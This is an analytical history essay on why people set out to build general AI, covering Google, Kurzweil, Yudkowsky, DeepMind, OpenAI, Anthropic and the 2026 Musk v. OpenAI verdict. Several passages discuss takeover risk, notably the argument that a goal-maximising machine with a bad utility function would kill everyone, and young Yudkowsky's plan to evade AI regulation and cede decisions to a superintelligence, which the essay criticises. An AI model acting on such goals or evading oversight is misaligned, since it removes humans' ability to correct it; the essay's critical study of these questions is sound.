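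These are real harms, but a user can survive a bad search result. Marti Hearst, a search expert at Berkeley, pointed out to Michels that dissatisfied users could easily switch to another engine. Switching would help much less if the machine could do basically anything. Page and Brin said little in these interviews about who would control such a machine or what would happen to the people whose work it could do. Even when Brin joked about HAL, he treated the killings as a software fault. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, the cause is badly chosen goals. HAL breaks down because its makers ordered it both to report truthfully and to hide the purpose of the mission.

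### A name and a date

Google could work towards general AI without using the name, but a much smaller group wanted to revive general AI as an explicit goal when most AI researchers avoided the subject. Around 2001, Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and entrepreneur, was collecting essays by people who still hoped to build general thinking machines, and considered calling the book *Real AI*. Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel held a workshop on AGI near Washington in 2006, the book came out under Legg's title in 2007, and the first full AGI conference met in Memphis in March 2008.

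Legg also wanted to say exactly what the goal was. In 2007 he and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote this as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that could simulate that environment. The sum runs over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Nobody can calculate it exactly, but it defined general intelligence mathematically, without requiring resemblance to people. The formula measures success at whatever goal the environment sets, so an agent could score very highly while pursuing something terrible.

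The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the subject a far larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). By "the singularity" he meant a future period of technological change so fast that it would transform human life. He argued that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by around 2020. He expected detailed brain scans to supply the software. He predicted that a computer would pass Turing's test by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045.

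Kurzweil promised an end to most disease, ageing and poverty. He also expected people to merge with their machines, so that humanity would become the superintelligence rather than live beside it. He discussed the dangers at length and conceded that no purely technical safeguard would hold against a greater intelligence. His best defence was to strengthen tolerance and liberty in society, in the hope that machines which grew out of that society would share its values. He rejected a general halt to research because he thought it would need totalitarian enforcement, drive the work underground and deny people the cures. In his account, general AI arrives through thousands of small commercial and scientific steps, without anyone in particular deciding to build it.

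Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves objected in 2011 that faster hardware doesn't produce software, and that the brain looks more complicated the more scientists learn about it. They were right that brain scans would not supply the programs in time. Kurzweil's date for human-level machines has held up much better than his account of how people would build them. He joined Google in December 2012 after Page hired him to work on getting computers to understand language.

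### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants a global ban on advanced AI, began by trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible. He was about 18 when he worked out what he took to be a proof that this was right. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay attacking his younger self, he reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. If life has no meaning, then every outcome is equally good, and the possibility makes no difference to any decision.
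2. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
3. Philosophers have argued about it for 2,500 years, so the question is probably too hard for human beings.
4. A superintelligence could answer it and would then do whatever was right.
5. So people should build one. Anyone who objects that it would wipe out humanity must believe either that this would be the right thing to do or that nothing is right.

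Yudkowsky warns that he doesn't trust his memory of the details, but an email he wrote in December 1998 supports his account. He wrote that "what matters is that the intelligence exist", and that once it existed, he would have handed over the responsibility.

No probability of extinction could count against this argument, because by its logic a machine that killed everyone would have been right to do so. Yudkowsky's mistake was in the fourth step, where he assumed that any mind that discovered what was right would feel compelled to do it. Even if moral truths exist and a machine can learn them, it won't act on them unless something in it motivates it to.

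His more practical reason for hurrying was the threat of self-replicating nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (2000) argued in *The Plan to Singularity* that it was the invention most likely to destroy humanity and that only a superintelligence could reliably prevent this. He therefore wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. This is Good's argument about survival with nanotechnology as the threat, and it raises the acceptable risk in the same way. He wrote that his supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI and evade any that succeeded, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. Under his plan, the machine would improve itself until it could decide what to do next.

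In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. His first serious doubt came that year. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people, presumably including Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Yudkowsky saw this as a small flaw in an otherwise perfect theory, but to fix it he had to work out how a programmer could give a machine a morality. He called the result "Friendly AI" and published a long design for it, *Creating Friendly AI*, in 2001. At this stage he treated friendliness as a precaution in case a superintelligence did not work out morality for itself.

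The argument that changed his mind came in late 2002, while he was trying to write a science-fiction story about a device that forces a chosen outcome to happen. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how he compared the imaginary device with natural selection and human intelligence. All three push the future into a narrow range of outcomes that would otherwise be very unlikely, yet natural selection and the device do it without thinking or wanting anything. He began to think of intelligence as a process that steers the future, and saw that its power to steer was separate from the outcome it steered toward.

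A simple model makes the separation clear. Suppose a machine chooses the action a with the highest expected score:

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the machine's estimate of how likely outcome o is if it takes action a, and U(o) is the score its design gives that outcome. A more intelligent machine estimates P better and searches more cleverly for actions. Neither improvement changes U, so a machine with a bad U only gets better at bringing about the outcomes that U scores highly. Yudkowsky applied this argument to his own 1997 design and concluded that it would have killed everyone and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, including "computers without programs to run".

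A commenter called Roko objected that many minds, including his own, don't maximise anything so simple. Yudkowsky agreed that people don't, but his argument didn't need every mind to do so, because one possible counterexample was enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence must be good. Showing that a real superintelligence would be fatal takes two more premises: that most goals, pursued with enough power, leave no room for people, and that programmers will probably fail to choose one of the exceptions. He believed both, but the insight of 2002 doesn't prove either.

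In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he should have said "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Other people who hoped to build AGI told him that if they stopped to work on safety, careless rivals would build it first. He had once said the same, but now answered that even the best available project could still kill everyone. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that being more careful than a rival makes a project safe, but it doesn't settle what a careful builder should do if a careless one is about to succeed.

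The institute's tax filings changed more slowly than its founder. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the organisation's later name, collects the purposes it gave:

| Years | Stated purpose |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 to 2006 | To create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 to 2009 | To develop safe, stable, self-modifying AGI, and foster research on AGI and on Friendly AI |
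| 2010 to 2012 | To develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chance of surviving new technology |
| 2013 to 2015 | To ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and to implement one only "as necessary" |

For several years after Yudkowsky decided he was not ready to build an AI, the institute still said that building one was its purpose. In 2008 it helped pay for OpenCog, an AGI project that Goertzel directed while he was also the institute's director of research. Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superintelligence once he knew how to give it the right goals.

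### Solving intelligence first

The Singularity Institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. At the August 2010 summit, a Londoner named Demis Hassabis announced that he meant to build AGI. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. According to Hodson, he had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who paid for the conference. The New York Times later reported that Yudkowsky introduced them. That November, Hassabis founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend since his schooldays.

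DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. The first half resembles Turing's reason from 1951, since Hassabis planned to learn from the brain's general methods without copying its wiring, and to test the resulting programs on games. The scope of the second half was new. Hassabis told the Observer that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macroeconomics and financial systems. If one machine can do all that, a scientist who cares about any of these problems has a reason to work on AGI instead of working on the problem directly.

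The reason holds only where the main obstacle is a shortage of intelligence. That is plausible for some of genomics, and the best evidence is AlphaFold, DeepMind's later program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It is much less plausible for climate change, where governments already know many measures that would help but disagree about who should pay. New cancer drugs also need trials in patients, no matter how intelligent the chemist who designs them.

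DeepMind's first investors did not all share the founders' reason for building AGI. Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that the company first raised. In a talk at the 2009 summit, he had said that his greatest fear was that the singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Bostrom, by contrast, had argued in 2003 that even a long delay would matter far less than a small increase in the risk of extinction. Elon Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology, not to earn a return. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype and a donor to the Singularity Institute, also invested partly to gain some influence over safety.

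Legg was among those who feared it. In 2011, in the *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He guessed that the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5 percent or might be 50, and said that nobody had a good estimate.

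Legg didn't say what probability would have made him stop, but he explained why he would not solve safety first. Researchers could not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so he thought any abstract analysis of its dangers would be shaky. Yudkowsky had concluded from the same ignorance that nobody should proceed. Legg also worried that greater public concern could backfire if large companies or governments panicked in secret and started an arms race.

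### The conditions of the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for about $600 million by Hodson's account. DeepMind already had cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games, but Hassabis expected to reach AGI sooner with Google's far greater computing power and no need to raise money. Page's reason had changed little since 2000. At a TED conference that March, he showed a film of DeepMind's program teaching itself to play video games and asked the audience to imagine applying the same intelligence to their schedules and information needs.

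The founders attached two conditions, and neither company has published them. The first was an ethics board, which Suleyman pressed for hardest, according to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Hodson's sources say that in the year before the sale both sides signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that would give the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever it was developed. One source said that all three founders had seats on the board. The second condition ruled out military and intelligence work with DeepMind's technology, Hassabis said in a 2015 interview.

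On paper, this was the most serious answer any builder of AI had yet given to the question of who decides, because a company had agreed to buy a technology and leave control of its most important product to a separate panel. But the two companies were to choose the panel's few members, and outsiders had no way to learn what it did or, at the end of 2014, whether it had met. The Guardian repeatedly asked for details and got one answer on the record, according to a copy of its report in *Deep Mind* (2018). In January 2016, Hassabis said that the companies had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well", but he didn't name its members. Later accounts describe a single meeting in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's SpaceX, after which that board lapsed. If so, the arrangement in Hodson's 2019 article, which one source called solid legal protection, either concerned a different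 body or existed mainly on paper.

DeepMind's founders evidently thought the protection was too weak, because they spent years negotiating for more independence. They proposed a legal structure closer to a charity's, arguing that no single company should control so powerful a technology. Google instead tightened its control. In November 2018, it announced that it would take over DeepMind's health division, and the division's panel of independent reviewers closed. In 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal, Google ended the talks on independence, and oversight of DeepMind's work went to a council made up mostly of senior Google executives. DeepMind depended on Google's money, having lost £282 million in 2017 alone, and if the founders left, they could not take the company or its computers with them.

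The military condition became harder to trace after 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and the combined unit began to build the models for all of Google's products. In 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from 2026, compares the terms on which Hassabis sold DeepMind with Google's later agreement with the US Department of War, and calls the result a cautionary tale. Without the text of the sale contract, outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke the condition, negotiated it away or was no longer bound by it because it had expired.

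## 2015 to 2021: building it before someone less careful does

Google's purchase of DeepMind gave other people a new reason to build general AI. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit and is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation.

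Altman argues that someone will build general AI anyway, so it is better that a more careful group does. This argument doesn't depend on AI being good for the world, so a person who expected general AI to be a disaster could accept it if they expected Google's version to be worse.

A month later, Altman proposed a plan to keep one company from controlling general AI. The group would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future because it spread power widely. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five technology entrepreneurs would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

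### What the founders said in public

OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit research company on 11 December 2015, in a statement that *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the same day. Its stated goal was to develop AI in the way that would most benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders expected that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

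The published text did not mention Google or any fear of concentrated power, although that fear was in both drafts that Musk and Altman had exchanged three days earlier. Musk wanted to ensure that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated", and Altman's version said that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". The published text instead expressed a hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

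In November, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, had explained the milder tone. He wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning, rather than any particular company. He also thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. He had also insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

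This doesn't show that the public reasons were false, because the founders also wrote privately about benefiting everyone, when they had no recruits to impress. But they chose which reasons to publish partly for their effect on recruits, and they left out the one that had started the project. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and said it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence for the second claim, and DeepMind's founders were trying to gain more independence from Google.

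OpenAI later removed the word "safely". It is in Conn's copy, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the day after the launch. The copy now on the company's website, OpenAI (2015), has "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". That copy carries the original date and no note of a change, so a reader can't tell when OpenAI removed the word or whether it meant anything by the removal. The earlier wording explicitly allowed OpenAI to hold back dangerous work.

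### How open OpenAI meant to be

The founders expected to need that latitude. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court record, warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the argument fairly. If AI improves very suddenly at some point, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

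Sutskever replied, three weeks after OpenAI was founded, that it would make sense to become less open as general AI got closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup".

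That March, Brockman expressed a view close to Sutskever's in a draft answer to a Wired fact-checker. He wrote that OpenAI thought giving away its research was best for now, but that it might later be better to delay sharing a dangerous technology. The founders were therefore willing to tell the public that openness was conditional, but they kept private how much it had to do with hiring. Brockman also argued that if many agents had about the same capability, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This works only if defending against AI is about as easy as attacking with it.

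### Computing power and control

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that large computing clusters helped but mattered less than ideas, which came from top people. By the summer of 2017 he had changed his mind. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published in its own defence, he explained that a big cluster used to allow a laboratory to run many experiments at once, but not to run a single large experiment faster, so a university could compete with Google. New methods now let hundreds of processors work on one experiment together, he wrote, and the smallest cluster that could compete was 10 to 100 times larger.

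Sutskever compared the situation to particle physics, where cleverness can't make up for an accelerator that is too small. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, had about 100,000. He thought general AI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware, which was still far more than OpenAI's donors were giving.

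The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he added that this would change quickly as the board grew. On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create such a dictatorship, and concluded that it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

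The argument for building general AI before someone else does is usually about how careful the builder is. Two of OpenAI's founders applied it to power, and realised that a group founded to stop one man from controlling general AI could end up giving control to another. They admitted that they hadn't seriously considered what success would mean, because doing so "seemed so hubristic", and that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. If they couldn't tell after working with him for almost two years, outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell from his essays.

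Musk ended the negotiations that day and left the board in February 2018.

### The charter, clause by clause

Just before Musk left, Brockman sent him a plan that called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". To keep it, Brockman wrote, OpenAI should do its best to remain a nonprofit, treat its fiduciary duty as owed to humanity, and put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." It should also make clear that it would not risk destroying the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". About ten weeks later, OpenAI published its charter, which contained much the same ideas under four headings.

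**Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that would harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. This made public a fear that the founders had cut from the 2015 announcement. In the same clause, OpenAI described its "primary fiduciary duty" as being to humanity. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put someone else's interests ahead of their own. The beneficiary is normally a known person who can complain to a court. Humanity can't do that and has no agreed way of saying what it wants, so OpenAI would have to judge whether it was doing its duty. The word "primary" also left room for other duties. OpenAI expected to need substantial resources, and promised only to minimise the resulting conflicts of interest.

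In the charter's clause on long-term safety, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The promise follows from the counterfactual argument, because someone who builds AGI only to keep it from careless people has no reason to go on once careful people are ahead. It is also the only place in the charter where OpenAI offered to give up something valuable. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and would negotiate the details case by case. The promise also covers only a rival that gets close "before we do". Two careful laboratories that were level could both keep racing without breaking it, even though a race is most dangerous when it is close.

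OpenAI said that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective. This is in tension with its promise to stop, because the more it does to stay ahead, the less likely the promise is to ever apply.

**Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI promised to work with other institutions and to provide public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its research. It expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, making official policy of a reservation Sutskever had expressed privately in 2016.

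OpenAI has never announced that a rival met its conditions for stepping aside. The principles it published in April 2026 no longer include the offer to step aside, according to a comparison by the news site index.vn. The heise online article *OpenAI redefines its mission* finds that OpenAI's emphasis has moved towards economic benefit.

### Why a nonprofit took investors

In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control and with a cap on what investors could earn. OpenAI said it did this because it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). In October, Altman said OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019). By then Microsoft had invested $1 billion.

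Fortune (2019) explained that OpenAI was at a disadvantage because corporate laboratories often belonged to companies with huge cloud computing businesses, so they didn't have to pay market rates for computer time. Fortune also wrote that OpenAI had a $1 billion endowment, but the billion was a pledge. Musk had promised in 2015 to cover whatever the other donors didn't, and he eventually gave about $38 million. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk complained that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash and that people whose names were on the website had contributed nothing. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that his fundraising had found an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments.

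OpenAI therefore argued that it had to be a leading laboratory to influence how AGI turned out, and that this required enormous computers, which investors would pay for but donors would not. The claim about computers has held up very well. The claim that OpenAI had to lead is weaker, since a group that only studied safety or advised governments would have needed far less money. In 2015, the founders had also said that freedom from financial obligations would let them focus better on a positive human impact. By that reasoning, taking investors' money would make that focus harder, even if the decision was justified.

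On the day they announced a company of their own, two of the founders, Brockman and Sutskever, also explained in *The OpenAI Mission* why AGI was worth building. They imagined a network of cheap computerised doctors, available to everyone, with more clinical experience than any person could gain. They compared AGI to a hyper-effective company, which can do great good or, without proper checks, great damage. Their examples of damage included cigarette companies and loggers who cut down rainforests.

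### How Musk v. OpenAI ended

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business and enriched themselves. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct up to $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). In *Musk vs. Altman*, Roytburg (2026) considered Brockman's private journal the most damaging evidence. In September 2017, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Two months later he wrote that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and converted it within three months, "then it was a lie".

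OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replied with longer extracts, in which Brockman was working out what to tell Musk and decided not to claim that they were committed. Musk himself had discussed turning OpenAI into a "B-corp or C-corp or something" that September. The longer extracts make Brockman look more honest with Musk, but they leave open the question about the billion dollars. A journal is about the best written evidence of motive there is, and Brockman's shows him thinking about the mission, his own wealth and how to get free of Musk, all within a few weeks.

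On 18 May 2026, nine jurors in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk announced an appeal. The trial had covered three of his dozens of claims, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported that his lawyers were preparing for a possible second phase on competition law.

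### Anthropic and the race to the top

Some of OpenAI's staff soon used its founding argument to justify leaving it. Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, resigned at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic. Amodei has since denied that the Microsoft deal was the reason. In interviews, he has said the group was convinced that larger models would keep becoming more capable and that making them safe would take separate work. He has also said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to pursue your own with people you trust. His explanation is more polite than Altman's email about Google, but starting a new laboratory makes sense as a way to reduce risk only if its founders expect to do better than the one they left.

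Anthropic set out its reasons at length in March 2023, in *Core Views on AI Safety*. It expected AI to have an enormous effect, perhaps within a decade, and pointed out that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. It argued that safety researchers needed to work on the largest models, because some dangers appear only in capable systems and a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. Anthropic recognised that building such models could speed up the technology it was worried about, but also that if careful people held back too much, they would be studying systems far behind the ones that mattered.

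Anthropic showed restraint with the first version of its model Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off a commercial race. Anthropic released Claude the following March, when the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use. The episode supports both sides of the argument, because it shows that a company can hold back a model for the sake of safety and that a competitor may then start the race anyway.

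*Core Views* also covered the possibility that making advanced AI safe is essentially impossible. Anthropic said its job would then be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could try to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) gives the fullest account of how one company is supposed to make a whole industry safer. Amodei writes that the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it. Anthropic's careful choices are supposed to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt its published safety methods, and they have to match its responsible practices because those practices attract talented people. He adds that the public can oversee the industry better when Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of risk.

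Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build the unsafe kind.

Some independent evidence suggests that competitors copy one another. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within about eight months. But the British government was also asking companies for safety policies before its AI summit that November, so Anthropic's policy wasn't the only influence. A written policy is also fairly easy to copy. Companies are probably least likely to copy precautions that would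 make them lose their lead, such as waiting six months to release a model.

Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, despite many mistakes. He is judging his own company, though, and nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without it.

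### Does entering the race lower the risk?

Some simple algebra shows what the counterfactual argument needs. Let q be the probability of catastrophe if the careful group stays out. If the group enters, it wins with probability w, and the risk is then p. Otherwise a rival wins, and the risk is r, which may differ from q because the new competitor has changed how the rival behaves. Entry lowers the risk only if

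w × p + (1 − w) × r < q

This is the same as

w × (q − p) > (1 − w) × (r − q)

The left side is what the world gains from the chance that the careful group wins, and the right side is what it loses if the group makes its rivals hurry and one of them wins anyway. The numbers below are illustrative, and each row assumes a 20 percent risk without the careful group.

| Chance that the careful group wins (w) | Risk if it wins (p) | Risk if a rival wins (r) | Total risk with entry | Effect of entry |
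| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 10% | 24% | 18.4% | Helps |
| 40% | 10% | 28% | 20.8% | Harms |
| 40% | 15% | 24% | 20.4% | Harms |
| 20% | 10% | 24% | 21.2% | Harms |
| 40% | 10% | 18% | 14.8% | Helps |

In the top row, the careful group would be twice as safe as the rival it is trying to beat, but its entry removes less than a tenth of the total risk. Raising r by four percentage points, or p by five, would turn that gain into a loss. The increase in p could easily happen if the careful group has to cut corners to keep up.

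In May 2015, Altman wanted someone better than Google to build general AI first, but he didn't consider how Google would respond to a serious competitor. People inside OpenAI did consider this. According to Piedmont Exedra, a young safety researcher warned Musk at a staff meeting that a race for AGI could be unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass".

The "race to the top" argument is a claim about r. If a careful company makes its rivals safer than they would have been without it, r falls below q, as in the bottom row. Entering the race then lowers the risk even if the company has no chance of winning. This argument is much better than Altman's, but it works only if the company improves its competitors' safety by more than it speeds them up. Amodei acknowledges both effects but doesn't measure them.

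Events after 2015 suggest that the competitive effect is large. OpenAI's founders entered because of DeepMind, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Musk founded a third laboratory, xAI, in 2023. Each new entrant makes the others less likely to win, including the careful ones. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) and found that extra teams can increase the danger because each has more reason to skimp on safety. Each group also judges its own carefulness, so the groups that overrate it most will be the keenest to enter.

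The inequality also has no risk cutoff. If rivals would run a 60 percent risk of catastrophe, a group that would run a 40 percent risk can truthfully claim to make the world safer by entering, provided it doesn't increase the rivals' risk. Jones's cutoff comes from comparing building AI with not building it. The counterfactual argument assumes that nobody can choose not to build it, so it can make almost any risk acceptable as long as somebody else's is higher. Amodei goes further than the argument requires when he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

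### If everyone could stop

All of these calculations assume that a rival will build general AI if the careful group stays out. Suppose instead that by staying out and campaigning, the group has a chance c of getting every laboratory to halt, and that a risk s remains even then, because someone might cheat. The risk of staying out is now

c × s + (1 − c) × q

With q at 20 percent and s at 2 percent, a 9 percent chance of a halt lowers this risk to about 18.4 percent, the same as the total in the top row of the table. Matching the bottom row, where the careful group also makes its rivals safer, would take about a 29 percent chance. So if entering means giving up the chance of a joint halt, losing even a modest chance can cancel the benefit of entering.

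A laboratory's leaders can tell governments what the technology does, and governments may take a warning more seriously from people who would lose money if it were heeded. But a laboratory also acquires investors and employees who would lose a great deal if the work stopped. In June 2015, Altman advised waiting to publish a letter on regulation until OpenAI was under way.

Altman said that a halt almost certainly couldn't happen. In November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he now wants to slow it down. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first has much to do with feasibility, since it assumes that those states would carry on while others stopped. The other two are reasons to build AI even if everyone could agree not to.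 Someone who holds them wants general AI for its own sake, and can't also justify building it just by saying that it is coming anyway.

The claim that a halt is infeasible is hard to dismiss, because a government would have to trust that its rivals had stopped too. But builders also help make the claim true. When Altman judged that nobody could stop AI, he was worried about one company. Amodei now writes of "a sizable number of actors", and some of them exist because Altman's argument convinced their founders.

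## 2021 to 2024: curing disease and raising growth

The argument that general AI is coming anyway may justify a careful group in building it, but it leaves out what the public would gain. In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman calculated that within ten years a new tax could fund payments of about $13,500 a year to every American adult, and that AI would greatly increase what the money could buy.

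### A dividend from companies and land

Altman expected software that can think to do more and more of people's work, which would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. Goods would become cheap too, because labour is a large part of what most of them cost to make. Moore's law is the observation that chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education and food halving every two years for decades. After twenty years, a house would cost about a thousandth as much.

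This is unlikely for houses, because land is much of the price of a house in an expensive city and AI can't make more of it. Altman wrote that robots could build a house very cheaply on "land you already own", but he also expected the value of land to roughly double in ten years.

Cheap labour is also bad for people who live on their wages. Altman admitted that unless policy changed, most people would end up worse off than they were already. He therefore proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land in cash. The fund would distribute both to all citizens over 18. He started from $50 trillion of companies and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double in a decade, and took off 15 percent because the tax would lower their prices:

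($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 0.85 × 2.5% ÷ 250 million adults ≈ $13,600

The result depends little on AI. The same tax would have paid about $6,800 at 2021 values, and Altman based the doubling of company values on average growth over the past century. He thought AI would make the plan politically feasible by creating much more wealth to share. He also expected it to lower the price of what people bought with the money.

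The fund would pay only Americans, whereas OpenAI's charter had named all of humanity as the beneficiary. The essay is more definite than the charter about who decides, since Congress would pass the tax and a constitutional amendment would limit it. The main danger it describes is that too few people will share the gains from a revolution that Altman called unstoppable. It doesn't mention machines escaping human control. OpenAI returned to the idea of a fund in April 2026, when it proposed a public wealth fund that AI companies would help pay for (Fortune, 2026).

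### AlphaFold as an argument

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could point to a finished result, a program called AlphaFold 2 that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take years. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, and by July 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

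DeepMind had promised to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. AlphaFold was its first convincing example of the second step. In 2021 Hassabis founded a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, to design drugs with AI. He suggested that AI might suit biology the way mathematics suits physics.

Chemists who know a protein's shape can look for a molecule that fits it. But many drugs fail much later, because they harm patients or don't help them, and knowing the protein's shape can't rule that out. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have Isomorphic's first drugs in human trials by the end of that year, but a year later he was aiming for the end of 2026.

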